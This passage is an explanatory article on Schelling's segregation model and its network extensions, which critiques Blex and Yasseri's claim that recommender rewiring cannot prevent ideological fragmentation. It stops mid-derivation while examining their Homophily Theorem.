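# Does Schelling's segregation model show that recommender systems cannot stop social ties from splitting along ideological lines?

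## What does Schelling's model show, and why is it applied to social media?

Schelling's segregation model is a simple model of how two groups of people come to live apart. Everyone in it is willing to live in a mixed neighbourhood and moves only when too few neighbours belong to their own group. These moves still produce neighbourhoods far more separate than anyone asked for. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the model in *Models of Segregation* (1969) and developed it in detail in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He was thinking of racial segregation in American cities, but researchers have since applied the model to many other kinds of sorting.

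Blex and Yasseri, two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied Schelling's model to social media in *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks* (2020). They argued that if people even slightly prefer connecting with their own kind, a network in which ties form and dissolve freely will split completely into separate camps. In their account, deliberately steering people towards the other side, which they call "positive algorithmic bias", would neither prevent the split nor slow it by much. They ask whether anyone can hold a platform to account for political unrest if no algorithm could have kept its network mixed.

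### Ties, exposure and attitudes

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form and keep ties with each other more often than they would by chance. Aversion is the narrower tendency to cut ties with dissimilar people, without preferring similar people when choosing new ties. A tie can be a friendship, a follow or any regular interaction. A cross-cutting tie connects people from different political camps.

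The cross-cutting share, x, is the fraction of all ties that join people in different camps. If 300 of a network's 1,000 ties join the two camps, x is 0.3. Whether that is low depends on the relative sizes of the camps. If the camps were equal, random ties would give an x of about 0.5. If they held 80 and 20 per cent of people, random ties would give 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so an x of 0.3 would be close to chance.

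Fragmentation is a fall in x, and it is complete when x reaches zero. Polarisation is distance between the camps in opinion (issue polarisation) or in feeling (affective polarisation). It can change while ties stay the same. For example, two camps can grow to loathe each other but keep every friendship and follow between them.

Platforms influence users' ties and whose posts they see mainly through two kinds of software. A link recommender suggests accounts to connect with, so it affects which ties form. An engagement ranker orders a feed by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time, and the platform retrains it on what users then do. The ranker can change whose posts a person sees without changing any ties. Blex and Yasseri's argument relies on rewiring, which means replacing one tie with another, whether the user or the platform does it.

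Public argument about "echo chambers" often conflates three outcomes: whom people have ties with, what they see (exposure), and what they think and feel (attitudes). Someone may follow a hundred accounts from the other camp but never see their posts because the ranking algorithm puts them at the bottom, while someone else may see such posts every day and like the other side less for it. Blex and Yasseri recognise this and cite evidence that exposure to opposing views can entrench people in their existing views. Their theorem is only about ties, so even if it holds, it gives no direct information about exposure or polarisation, although their discussion extends to polarisation and social unrest.

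Blex and Yasseri apply Schelling's housing model to social media because people can sort themselves faster online. Distance and time slow the sorting of offline networks, and a shock can disrupt the process before it has gone far. Online, people choose from an enormous supply of possible contacts and can change their minds at once, so whatever tendency they have to sort can take effect freely. Schelling probably would not have objected to this use of his model. He wrote that his analysis covered any division into two groups, as long as it was exhaustive and people could recognise who belonged to each group, and his examples included officers and enlisted men, and students and faculty.

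### The grid model

Schelling played his model by hand, as a kind of solitaire, on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. The rules are short:

1. Scatter agents of two types at random over the board, leaving a good number of cells vacant. In Schelling's main example 138 agents shared 208 cells. An agent's type never changes.
2. Each agent looks at the eight cells around it and works out what share of its neighbours are of its own type, ignoring vacant cells.
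3. It compares that share with its tolerance threshold, the smallest share of similar neighbours with which it is content to stay.
4. A content agent stays put. A discontented agent moves to the nearest vacant cell whose surroundings meet its threshold.
5. Play continues until nobody wants to move.

Schelling first set the threshold at one half. At the random start, the two types had on average 53 and 46 per cent similar neighbours, and 43 of the 138 agents were discontented. When the agents stopped moving, the averages were about five-sixths and four-fifths. The share of agents with no neighbour of the other type rose from roughly 10 per cent to about 40 per cent. When the agents moved in a different order from the same start, two-thirds of them ended with no neighbour of the other type.

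The thresholds did not require any of this segregation. Schelling's agents insisted that half their neighbours be similar to them, and they ended up with four-fifths. A chequerboard pattern or alternating diagonal lines would have given everyone exactly half. Segregation beyond what the individuals' own thresholds require is called overshoot, and it is the model's distinctive result. If people insisted on living only among their own kind, the outcome would be predictable without a model.

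A small example shows where the excess comes from. If the threshold is 3/8, an agent of type A whose eight surrounding cells hold three As and five Bs has exactly enough similar neighbours, 37.5 per cent, and stays. If one of those As leaves and its cell stays empty, only two of the agent's seven remaining neighbours are similar, or 29 per cent, so the agent moves too. Its departure takes a similar neighbour away from each of the two remaining As next to it, and either of them may then drop below the threshold.

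An agent that moves can also make its new neighbours want to leave. Suppose a B has two Bs among its five neighbours (40 per cent) and is content. If an A then settles in a vacant cell beside it, only two of its six neighbours are Bs (33 per cent), and it wants to move.

The overshoot comes from what economists call an externality, an effect of someone's choice on others that the chooser doesn't take into account. An agent in Schelling's model considers only its own surroundings when it moves, but its move also changes both neighbourhoods for everyone else. The old one becomes worse for the agent's own type and better for the other type, while the new one becomes better for its own type and worse for the other. Both effects push towards separation, and nothing counteracts them, because the threshold sets a minimum share of similar neighbours but no maximum. An agent surrounded by eight of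 its own kind therefore has no reason to leave.

Schelling's results give reason for caution about the claim, common in popular accounts, that a very weak preference is enough to produce segregation. With a threshold of about one third, his boards ended with fewer than 1.5 similar neighbours for every dissimilar one, and he called the resulting segregation slight. With a threshold of one half, the ratio was more than four to one. Most of the rise came between thresholds of about 35 and 50 per cent. He also noticed that overshoot weakened when agents took a larger area into account, at least with moderate demands and groups of similar size. This is relevant when the model is applied to people with several hundred online contacts.

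Two of Schelling's variations matter for interpreting a divided network. In one, agents wanted three similar neighbours out of the eight surrounding cells and did not care how many of the other type lived nearby. They separated about as much as agents who demanded a majority, ending with just over 75 per cent similar neighbours. The pattern therefore gives little evidence about motive, because people seeking their own type can produce the same pattern as people avoiding the other type. In the second variation, one type was nearly twice as demanding as the other, yet both ended up almost equally segregated. This is partly because being neighbours is mutual, so one group cannot withdraw without isolating the other.

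### The bounded neighbourhood and its tipping point

Schelling's second model uses a single area with a fixed boundary instead of a grid. Everyone would prefer to be inside, other things equal, but people differ in the ratio of the two groups they will accept across the whole area. People inside leave when the ratio exceeds their limit, the least tolerant first, and people outside enter when they find the ratio acceptable.

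Suppose tolerance falls in a straight line across a group of N members, from the most tolerant, who accepts up to *a* members of the other group for each member of their own, to the least tolerant, who accepts none. When W members are inside, they are the W most tolerant, and the least tolerant of them accepts a ratio of *a*(1 − W/N). All W are therefore content as long as at most *a*W(1 − W/N) members of the other group are inside.

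Schelling's first example had 100 white and 50 Black people, with *a* equal to 2 for both groups. Twenty-five of each could live in the area contentedly. But other whites outside the area also find a one-to-one ratio acceptable, so they move in and tilt the ratio. Some Black residents then leave, which tilts it further. The only stable outcomes are an all-white area and an all-Black area. Which one occurs depends on the starting numbers and on which group moves faster.

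Greater tolerance can add a third stable state, in which the two groups are mixed. With *a* equal to 5 and 100 people in each group, this state has 80 of each inside, since 5 × 80 × 0.2 = 80. The area settles there whenever it starts with a little over 40 per cent of each group present. For equal groups, Schelling put the threshold for a stable mixed state at *a* = 3. But with *a* equal to 5, the mixed state disappears if one group is twice as large as the other.

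This is also Schelling's model of tipping, which occurs when enough newcomers enter that the earlier residents begin to leave. One of his cases came from a study of Russell Woods, an area of about 700 houses. Black families bought a few houses there in 1955, and the third sale convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. They had 40 houses a year later and more than half within another two years. In Schelling's examples, tipping can begin before the ratio reaches the limit of what a typical resident will tolerate, because the least tolerant residents can leave first and change the ratio for everyone else. He thought the same could happen to clubs, schools and occupations, and reported that an ice cream parlour in Lexington, Massachusetts, had tipped to teenagers, lost its other customers and closed. An online forum resembles the parlour more than the grid, because people join or leave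 it as a whole.

### How general is the result?

Schelling worked with coins and a few dozen random starting arrangements. Later researchers used computers and mathematical proofs, and found that groups still end up more segregated than individuals require under many changes to the rules. Whether the groups separate completely depends on the details of those rules.

The best-known extension concerns people who want to live in mixed areas. Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, gave every agent a strict preference for an even mix and let agents move, one at a time, to the best vacant cell. Their first set of agents ranked being in a majority second and found any minority position equally bad. On a board of 100 by 100 cells, the number of separate clusters fell from about 2,000 to about 12, compared with about 4 under Schelling's original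 preferences. So the agents segregated almost completely even though each of them preferred an even mix.

Pancs and Vriend then removed the bias. Their second set of agents also liked a 50–50 mix best but disliked being in a 70 per cent majority exactly as much as being in a 30 per cent minority. The large board stayed close to random, with about 1,700 clusters. On a grid, a preference for integration does not prevent segregation if people who cannot have an even mix would rather be in the majority than in the minority. If they are indifferent between the two, most of the segregation goes away. Blex and Yasseri cite the result without this condition, as though any preference for integration led to segregation.

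Pancs and Vriend found stronger segregation on a ring with no vacant cells, where agents move by squeezing in between two others. They proved that the agents end up in two solid blocks whatever the ring's length, even with the unbiased preferences. The only places with an even mix are then the two borders between the blocks. Every agent that gets a turn moves to a border and pushes the agents already there back towards the interior. In their example with 20 agents, only four at a time had the even mix that all 20 wanted, although other arrangements would have given it to everyone.

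Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, also studied a ring and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Each of their agents looks at the *w* nearest agents on either side and is content if at least half of these 2*w* neighbours are of its own type. At each step, two discontented agents of opposite types swap places if both gain. Brandt and colleagues proved that the swapping almost surely stops, and that the average length of a single-type stretch at that point does not depend on the size of the population and grows only as a power of *w*. Most people end up in what the paper calls "nearly integrated" neighbourhoods.

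The proof relies on "firewalls", which are runs of *w* + 1 agents of one type. Each agent in a firewall has at least *w* similar agents among its 2*w* neighbours, so it stays content whatever happens outside the firewall. Firewalls of both types form fairly close to any given spot, and a stretch of As cannot grow through a firewall of Bs.

The two rings differ so much because their agents follow different rules for moving. In Pancs and Vriend's version, contented agents may still move to a better place or to a random one that is equally good, and they can insert themselves wherever they like. In Brandt and colleagues' version, contented agents never move, so the first acceptable arrangement becomes permanent. Rare mistakes can prevent this. Brandt and colleagues describe earlier work by the economist Peyton Young in which agents also swap places on a ring but occasionally accept a swap that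 harms them, and total segregation emerges in the long run.

Schelling's model produces more segregation in two dimensions than in one. In *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*, Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015) proved that on a grid, with a threshold slightly below one half, single-type regions reach a size exponential in the area each agent considers. Blex and Yasseri describe this paper as an analysis of the one-dimensional model that finds a high probability of segregation, but it analyzes the two-dimensional model. The corresponding one-dimensional paper found near-integration.

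Applied to social media, Schelling's model gives good reason to expect more separation than people want. Expecting complete separation requires further assumptions about who moves, how often, and what errors they make.

### Do people have the preferences the model needs?

Geographers and sociologists have used survey data to argue over a separate question, whether real households behave like Schelling's agents. There is a similar dispute about how people behave online.

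Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, defended the model using a survey in which people in Los Angeles filled in an ideal neighbourhood around their own home. Sixty per cent of Black respondents, 66 per cent of Hispanic respondents, 72 per cent of white respondents and 75 per cent of Asian respondents wanted at least three of the eight adjacent homes to belong to their own group. Few people wanted their own group to dominate completely, but no single mix could satisfy everyone.

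They then simulated a city with three groups of nearly equal size, whose members also cared about housing quality and the income of the area. Segregation stayed low when households sought 20 per cent similar neighbours. It became high at 40 per cent, and raising the target further added little. The jump occurs because each group makes up about a third of a neighbourhood that mirrors the city, which is enough for people who want 20 per cent but not for those who want 40. So whether a preference is mild depends on the group's share of the population. Wanting half of one's contacts to be like-minded is a strong preference in a small political minority but a modest one in a large group.

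Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, challenged the use of a strict threshold. With a threshold of one half, an agent is as dissatisfied with 49 per cent similar neighbours as with none, and as satisfied with 50 per cent as with 100. Bruch and Mare simulated a far larger city than Schelling's, with 250,000 dwellings and equal numbers of Black and white agents, and varied how agents rated neighbourhoods. Very high segregation appeared only with strict thresholds. People's answers to survey vignettes changed gradually with the racial mix, and simulated agents that followed those answers segregated far less than Schelling's, even though most respondents were unwilling to be in the minority.

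Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, disputed the conclusion that tipping in a population depends on tipping in the individual. Part of the argument was about how much randomness a modeller should allow in people's choice of where to live. Bruch and Mare (2008), in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, replied that they too had since examined the role of random error. After this exchange, it is unsafe to say either that gradual preferences prevent segregation or that the shape of preferences makes no difference. The same uncertainty applies to online ties, since people may unfollow others once some limit is passed or just become a little more likely to do so with each irritation.

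No one in this debate needs to hold that preferences caused American segregation. Clark and Fossett accept that discrimination and other forces operate alongside preferences. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page in an online research notebook, praises the model highly but denies that it has any bearing on how racial segregation in America arose. Schelling himself left out organised exclusion and economic inequality, and allowed that individual choice might rank only third, behind both. His model shows that a mechanism can produce a pattern, but data are needed to determine how much of an actual pattern it did produce.

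### What the model takes for granted

Four of Schelling's assumptions matter a great deal when his model is applied to online contacts. The first is that each agent's type is fixed, which is reasonable for race but doubtful for political opinion. In network research terms, his model includes selection (choosing ties by similarity) but not influence (becoming more similar to one's contacts). Where influence operates, two people can become alike because they stayed in touch, so a tie between people with opposing views can stop being cross-cutting without anyone ending it.

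Schelling's agents can also move without penalty, and he kept 25 to 30 per cent of the cells vacant so that they could do so easily. Unfollowing someone is probably closer to this than selling a house is. But a household that moves gives up all its neighbours at once, whereas a user can drop one contact and keep the rest.

The agents also know only the present mix and do not foresee what others will do. An agent who knew that similar neighbours were coming might settle in a place that does not yet meet its threshold, and so travel less. But white residents who expect an area to tip may leave early, and so help to tip it. Schelling's agents find the nearest acceptable place themselves, whereas on a platform a link recommender often supplies the list of candidates.

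Finally, nobody in the basic model tries to keep the mix, but Schelling also considered what would happen if somebody did. In one case, the tolerant groups, with *a* equal to 5, lose their stable mix because whites outnumber Black people by two to one. Capping the number of whites in the area at 40 restored a stable mix, with about as many Black residents. In other cases, both groups had to be capped, and where their tolerances did not overlap at all, no cap on numbers could help. Whether intervention worked in Schelling's paper therefore depended on how tolerant people were and what the planner controlled. Pancs and Vriend were more pessimistic about incentives. They remarked that simply rewarding integrating moves or taxing segregating ones would not work, though they left the design of a better scheme to others.

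## Does the same thing happen when people cut ties instead of moving house?

Unlike Schelling's households, people on a social network can change their contacts one at a time. In models where agents move between positions in a network, they segregate much as they do on Schelling's grid. Agents who cut single ties also separate, but they end up with barely more similar contacts than their thresholds require, and in most versions some ties between the groups survive.

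### Moving around a fixed network

In *Segregation in networks*, Fagiolo, Valente and Vriend (2007) replaced the grid with networks of 100 positions joined by fixed links. About 30 positions were vacant, and agents of two types filled the rest at random. The tolerance threshold was one half. At each step, one agent inspected every vacant position and took the best one, so even a contented agent might move to a position that was just as good.

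Fagiolo, Valente and Vriend compared six kinds of network, including grids, random networks and "scale-free" networks, in which a few hubs hold a large share of the links. Segregation was similar in all of them. In *Segregation in Networks* (2005), the working paper behind the article, they report that with eight links per position, an agent's share of similar neighbours ended on average 18 to 23 percentage points away from 50 per cent, depending on the network. If everyone was content by then, agents who asked for 50 per cent similar neighbours got about 70 per cent.

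The authors concluded that segregation comes from how agents move, not from the geometry of a grid. They also suspected that building links between distant communities would do little to reduce it unless people's preferences changed. Their simulations don't test this directly, because they never added links specifically between the two types. One result is mild evidence against it, since segregation fell in every kind of network as the number of links per agent rose. When an agent has 50 neighbours, losing one changes its neighbourhood very little, so one move is less likely to set off another. Even so, well-connected networks stayed more segregated than chance would make them.

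Fagiolo and colleagues had in mind cases like changing jobs, where someone replaces one whole set of coworkers with another. Leaving one online forum for another is similar, but following and unfollowing individual accounts is not. Fagiolo and colleagues left it to later research to study networks in which people choose their own ties.

### Cutting ties one at a time

Henry, Prałat and Zhang (2011), in *Emergence of segregation in evolving social networks*, supplied a model of that kind. Their agents have only aversion and choose new contacts blindly. Everyone has a fixed trait, such as a position on a political scale, and the length of a tie is the distance between the two people's traits, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The rules are:

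1. Pick one tie at random.
2. The two people end it with probability *d* × *p*, where *d* is the tie's length and *p* is the strength of aversion, a number above 0 and no greater than 1.
3. If they end it, one of the two, chosen by the toss of a coin, forms a new tie with someone picked at random from the whole network.

The total number of ties therefore never changes. If *p* is 0.1, a tie of length 1 has a 10 per cent chance of ending whenever it comes up, and a tie of length 0.25 has a 2.5 per cent chance.

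To find where this leads, Henry and colleagues sorted the lengths into K equal bands and gave every tie in band *i* the length *i*/K. Even the most similar pairs then have a length of 1/K, so no tie is permanent. They also spread the traits evenly, so that a new tie is equally likely to fall into any band. Every band therefore gains ties at the same rate, while band *i* loses them at a rate proportional to *i* times the number of ties in it. Gains and losses match when the number of ties in a band is proportional to 1/*i*. In the long run,

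share of ties with length *i*/K = 1/(*i* · H_K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

For K = 4, H_K is 25/12, and the shares of ties from the shortest band to the longest are 48, 24, 16 and 12 per cent. A random network would have 25 per cent in each band, so aversion nearly doubles the share of the shortest ties and roughly halves the share of the longest. The network is strongly segregated, but far from completely.

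The strength of aversion, *p*, does not appear in the formula and affects only the speed of adjustment. With four bands and *p* = 1, the slowest part of the adjustment is half done once each tie has come up about twice on average. With *p* = 0.05, each tie has to come up about 40 times on average. The starting network does not affect the final shares either, even if every tie in it is long.

Henry and colleagues present this as a network version of Schelling's result, in which segregation emerges no matter how slight the aversion. But *p* is an odd measure of aversion, because it scales the chance of ending every tie, short or long, by the same factor. With four bands, people are four times as likely to end their longest ties as their shortest, whether *p* is 1 or 0.05. A mild aversion would more naturally mean that people drop dissimilar contacts only slightly more often than similar ones,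 and the ratio of those two rates does change the outcome.

With finer bands, the shortest ties become nearly permanent and long ties grow rarer. Henry and colleagues showed that the share of ties above any given length tends to zero as the number of bands, K, increases, but it falls very slowly. In a random network, half the ties would span more than half the scale. By their formula, 13 per cent of ties still span more than half the scale with 100 bands, and 7 per cent with 10,000.

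Ties between people with similar traits also don't have to produce separate camps. When traits are spread evenly, everyone ends up tied to people slightly to either side of them, forming something like a continuous chain. Distinct clusters form only when traits are already bunched. Henry and colleagues illustrated this with 100 people and 300 ties, placing half the people in the lowest quarter of the scale and half in the highest.

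### The balance between old ties and new ones

The same reasoning gives a general formula for two camps. Suppose that people replace every tie that ends. Let *q* be the share of new ties that are cross-cutting, μ_d the rate at which cross-cutting ties end, and μ_s the rate at which similar ties end. Over a short period, cross-cutting ties that end make up μ_d*x* of all ties, and similar ties that end make up μ_s(1 − *x*). A share *q* of the replacements cross between camps, so

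change in *x* = *q*[μ_d*x* + μ_s(1 − *x*)] − μ_d*x* = *q*μ_s(1 − *x*) − (1 − *q*)μ_d*x*.

In the last expression, the first term counts similar ties that give way to cross-cutting ones, and the second counts the opposite. The mix stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

*x* = *q*μ_s / (*q*μ_s + (1 − *q*)μ_d).

In other words, the ratio of cross-cutting to similar ties in the network equals their ratio among new ties multiplied by the ratio of their lifetimes. If half of new ties are cross-cutting, and cross-cutting ties last a tenth as long as similar ones, the network has one cross-cutting tie for every ten similar ones, so *x* is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

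Henry and colleagues' model with K = 2 is a special case in which half of new ties are long, long ties end at rate *p*, and short ties end at rate *p*/2. The *p* cancels out of the formula, which gives *x* = (*p*/4)/(*p*/4 + *p*/2) = 1/3. Their own formula gives the same answer, 1/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3.

However fast people drop cross-cutting ties, *x* reaches zero only if the top of the fraction is zero, which happens when no new tie crosses between the camps (*q* = 0) or when similar ties never end (μ_s = 0). In the second case, people keep replacing each cross-cutting tie until it lands inside a camp, where it stays. Henry and colleagues' model avoids this because it gives even the closest pairs a length above zero. Without that minimum, two camps, each with identical members, would separate completely under any aversion. Real ties between like-minded people do end, as people lose interest,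 change jobs or close their accounts.

Ordinary turnover of this kind also makes the strength of aversion matter again. Suppose that half of new ties cross, that 5 per cent of all ties end each month for reasons unrelated to politics, and that aversion ends a further 1 per cent of the cross-cutting ones. *x* then settles at 5/11, or 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that chance would give. If aversion ends a further 20 per cent instead, *x* settles at 17 per cent. The gap between the current mix and the final one closes at the rate *q*μ_s + (1 − *q*)μ_d. With the weaker aversion, that rate is 5.5 per cent a month, so half the gap closes in about a year.

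### Why cutting ties causes so little overshoot

Agents in Henry and colleagues' model have no tolerance threshold, so segregation cannot overshoot one. Anastasi and Dalla Riva (2025) restore the threshold in *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs*. Their simulation has 1,000 agents in two groups, who each start by making 80 random ties. At every step, an agent whose share of similar contacts is below its threshold drops one contact from the other group. An agent with fewer than 40 contacts left adds one at random. They ran each setting 100 times, stopping each run when every agent met its threshold or after 1,000 steps.

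With equal groups and thresholds of up to 0.45, the average share of similar contacts stayed at 0.50. With higher thresholds, it ended about 0.02 above the threshold, at 0.52 for a threshold of 0.5, 0.77 for 0.75 and 0.92 for 0.9. In Schelling's model, a threshold of 0.5 led to a share of about 0.8.

Cutting a tie between two dissimilar people removes a dissimilar contact from both. Suppose an agent of type A has four As among its ten contacts and wants half. It drops two Bs and now has four As out of eight. One of those Bs had five Bs among its own ten contacts and now has five out of nine, or 56 per cent. Nobody's share of similar contacts has fallen, so the cuts give nobody else a reason to cut ties. On Schelling's grid, by contrast, one agent's departure can cause others to leave.

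Adding contacts can bring the externality back, because a new contact of the other type can push an agent below its threshold, just as a new neighbour can on the grid. Anastasi and Dalla Riva describe a sparse model of this kind that Gretha and colleagues published in 2018. Its 1,000 agents each started with four ties and had a threshold of one half, and the network ended more segregated than they wanted. Agents set off cascades of dissatisfaction when they chose new contacts at random, and fewer when they chose from their own group.

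Part of the difference between sparse and dense networks is arithmetic. If ties start out random, and every agent with fewer than half similar contacts is raised to exactly half while the rest stay as they are, the average share of similar contacts ends up above half, because some agents started there by chance. With 80 contacts each, the average is 52 per cent, which accounts for all of Anastasi and Dalla Riva's overshoot at a threshold of 0.5. With four contacts each, it is 59 per cent, before any cascade. With eight, as on Schelling's board, it is 57 per cent, so chance explains only a small part of the segregation there.

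Anastasi and Dalla Riva attribute their result to density: when an agent has many contacts, each cut changes its mix only slightly. They did not run a sparse version or one in which agents move, so their experiment can't separate the effect of density from that of the rule. Fagiolo and colleagues' results suggest that density matters. But a cut never lowers anyone's share of similar contacts, however many contacts they have.

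Their rule also lets agents drop many contacts without replacing them. An agent with 40 similar contacts out of 80 can meet a threshold of 0.9 by dropping 36 of the dissimilar ones, which leaves it with 44. If people replaced every contact they dropped, they would add themselves to more strangers' networks, and some of those strangers would then start cutting ties too.

Cutting a tie affects others differently from moving house, because the person on the other end loses a contact they may have wanted to keep. When one group wanted 50 per cent of its contacts to be similar and the other wanted 90 per cent, both ended up with about 90 per cent. The less tolerant group effectively sets the mix for everyone, much as in Schelling's variation with unequal demands.

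Small groups had a harder time. When the minority made up 5 per cent of agents and both groups wanted 85 per cent of their contacts to be similar, only 24 of the 100 runs settled within 1,000 steps. The authors suspect that minority agents rarely found each other through random new ties, while majority agents kept connecting to the minority. When the minority made up 15 per cent and both groups wanted half their contacts to be similar, minority agents ended with 51 per cent and majority agents with 97 per cent, though random ties alone would have given the majority 85 per cent.

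Anastasi and Dalla Riva's agents stop cutting ties once they are content, whereas Henry and colleagues' agents never stop. But neither rule fragments the network completely unless agents insist on having only similar contacts or never lose the similar contacts they have.

Near-complete separation can return if people care about the groups their ties form. In *Phase transitions in social networks inspired by the Schelling model*, Avetisov, Gorsky and colleagues (2018) gave agents a preference for trios of similar people joined by at least two ties. Their program repeatedly picks two ties and swaps their partners, so everyone keeps the same number of contacts. It always accepts a swap that adds such trios, and accepts one that removes *n* of them with probability e^(−*gn*), where *g* is the strength of the preference. Without any counteracting preference, the network split into two clusters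 for any *g* above zero, and the few ties left between them quickly became fewer as *g* rose.

A taste that is weak for each trio can be strong for each tie, so this only looks like Schelling's point about mild preferences. The main simulations had 256 agents with about 38 contacts each. If half of those contacts are similar, one more similar contact creates about 19 new trios around the agent. An exchange that turns two cross-cutting ties into two similar ones affects four agents, so it adds about 76 trios. With *g* at only 0.1, the program would accept the reverse exchange about once in 2,000 attempts. The effect also grows as the camps separate, because an agent with more similar contacts gains more trios from the next one. In the balance formula, μ_d would keep rising relative to μ_s.

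### When new contacts come through old ones

So far, *q* has been a fixed number. In practice, people often meet through someone they both know, and link recommenders commonly suggest friends of friends. Network researchers call this triadic closure, because the new tie completes a triangle. It makes *q* depend on *x*, the current share of ties that are cross-cutting. With two equal camps, a friend of a friend belongs to the other camp if exactly one of the two steps crosses camps, so *q* = 2*x*(1 − *x*). If 20 per cent of ties are cross-cutting, 32 per cent of friends of friends are in the other camp.

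Henry and colleagues expected triadic closure to make segregation faster and more severe. Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*. In their model, people find candidates for new ties either at random or through a contact (triadic closure), accept similar candidates more readily, and then drop one of their existing ties at random. Triadic closure amplified the effect of this preference for similar people as long as the groups were of comparable size and some new ties came from random meetings. When every new tie came through existing contacts, even a moderate preference split the network completely.

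Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, argued by contrast that triadic closure can reduce segregation. They studied large networks in which ties form independently, with one probability within groups and another between them. They proved that connecting a randomly chosen pair of unconnected people who share a contact raises the share of ties between groups if and only if the network is homophilous, meaning that ties are more likely within groups than between them. In such networks, these pairs are often unconnected because they are dissimilar. Abebe and colleagues objected that Asikainen and colleagues had built a preference for similar people into the triadic closure step, whereas their own model made every such pair equally likely to connect.

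Much of this disagreement comes from what triadic closure is compared with. In the example above, 32 per cent of friends of friends are in the other camp. That is more than the 20 per cent among existing ties, so unbiased triadic closure makes the network more mixed. But it is less than the 50 per cent among strangers, so people who meet only through their contacts end up more separate than people who meet at random. Abebe and colleagues also proved that closing a triangle in a homophilous network adds less mixing than a random new tie would.

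When *x* is close to zero, *q* is about 2*x*, and the change in *x* in the balance formula is about *x*(2μ_s − μ_d). So if all new ties come through existing contacts (triadic closure), two equal camps separate completely once cross-cutting ties end more than twice as fast as similar ones. But *x* stays above zero if even a small, steady fraction of new ties comes from random meetings and similar ties sometimes end.

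Amplification also makes it harder to infer people's preferences from a divided network. Asikainen and colleagues fitted their model to several real networks, including links between American political blogs and Facebook friendships at a large university. In these two, the underlying preference could be up to about 60 per cent weaker than the observed separation suggests. This upper limit assumes that all new ties came through existing contacts and that the network had reached a stable state.

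The most optimistic result about meeting through contacts comes from Bramoullé, Currarini and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks*. In their model, newcomers arrive one at a time and connect to existing members. They find some members directly, with a bias towards their own type, and the rest by searching among the contacts of those they have found. If they search without regard to type, the mix of types among the people who connect to any given member approaches that of the whole population as that member ages. The paper calls this long-run integration. It occurs however strong the bias in direct meetings, provided that newcomers make at least some ties by searching and that the types are not completely cut off from each other. If the search is also biased, long-run integration generally does not occur.

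Long-run integration happens because older members receive more and more of their new ties through search, which reaches a more mixed set of people than direct meetings do. This applies only to the ties that older members receive. The ties that newcomers form stay biased towards their own group, because some of them always come from direct meetings. Suppose there are two equal groups, 80 per cent of direct meetings are within a group, and newcomers make half their ties by searching. By Bramoullé and colleagues' formula, 71 per cent of newcomers' ties are then within their own group, which is below 80 per cent but well above the 50 per cent of an even mix.

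They looked for the same pattern in about 208,000 physics papers published between 1985 and 2003, treating a citation as a tie and a field as a type. Direct citations were often heavily biased towards the same field. Nuclear physics made up 8 per cent of all papers but received 69 per cent of the direct citations made by nuclear physics papers. As a paper gathered more citations, the proportion from its own field fell, which they read as some evidence of gradual integration.

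This model suits citations because nobody can withdraw one, but social media users can unfollow accounts, so the result applies only partly to social media. A long-established account would attract a mixed following if newcomers chose freely among the accounts their contacts follow. The following would stay mixed only if people from the other camp were no quicker to leave than people from the account's own camp.

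## What does the theorem that no recommender can stop fragmentation say, and does its proof hold?

In most models where people cut ties one at a time, some ties between the camps survive. Blex and Yasseri, however, concluded that the camps separate completely and that a platform cannot prevent this, even by forcibly replacing ties between similar people with ties between the camps. Neither claim follows from their assumptions. Complete separation does follow from harsher assumptions, but even then a platform can keep the network partly mixed by continuing to rewire ties.

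### The model and its three results

The model has two types of people, whose types never change. At the start, half of all ties are cross-cutting, which Blex (2020), in *How social media echo chambers emerge*, described as essentially the most diverse network possible. The network then develops as follows:

1. One new tie forms at each step.
2. With probability p_t, the new tie joins two people of the same type. Otherwise it is cross-cutting.
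3. This probability depends on the current cross-cutting share: p_t = f(*x*).
4. Existing ties can end, but older ties are likelier to survive.

The function *f* represents homophily. It is increasing, so the more cross-cutting ties there are, the more likely the next tie is to join similar people. It is concave, so it rises steeply at first and then more gently. It also satisfies f(1) = 1, so if every tie were cross-cutting, the next one would certainly join two similar people. The square root, f(*x*) = √*x*, meets all three conditions and is easy to calculate with.

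Blex and Yasseri's main result, the Homophily Theorem, is that p_t tends to 1 as the number of steps grows. Eventually almost every new tie joins similar people, and the network splits into two homogeneous clusters. To prove this, they show that the rate at which p_t changes tends to zero, and conclude that p_t has reached its maximum, 1.

In another theorem, Blex and Yasseri conclude that weak ties do not hinder the split between the camps. Weak ties are loose acquaintanceships, which sociologists credit with linking circles that would otherwise have no contact.

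The remaining result concerns a platform that converts a share φ of the ties between similar people into cross-cutting ties. Blex and Yasseri infer that no value of φ is enough to keep the network mixed, because a number of ties in their equation eventually "becomes negative". Blex explained that keeping the network even somewhat mixed would mean rewiring more connections than exist. Blex and Yasseri also report that rewiring has a negligible effect on the speed of fragmentation.

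### Checking the Homophily Theorem

The theorem conflicts with its own assumptions. Because *f* is strictly increasing and f(1) = 1, f(*x*) is below 1 whenever *x* is below 1. With the square root, for example, p_t cannot exceed 0.95 unless more than 90 per cent of ties are cross-cutting. So p_t can approach 1 only if nearly all ties are cross-cutting, but the theorem's conclusion is that almost none are.

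The last step of the proof is mistaken. Knowing that a quantity's rate of change tends to zero is not enough to determine where the quantity ends up. For example, the rate of change of 0.62 + 0.09/(1 + *t*) tends to zero, and the quantity levels off at 0.62.

To find where p_t really goes, suppose that the network has *E* ties and that none of them end. The next tie is cross-cutting with probability 1 − f(*x*), so on average

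change in *x* = [1 − f(*x*) − *x*] / (*E* + 1).

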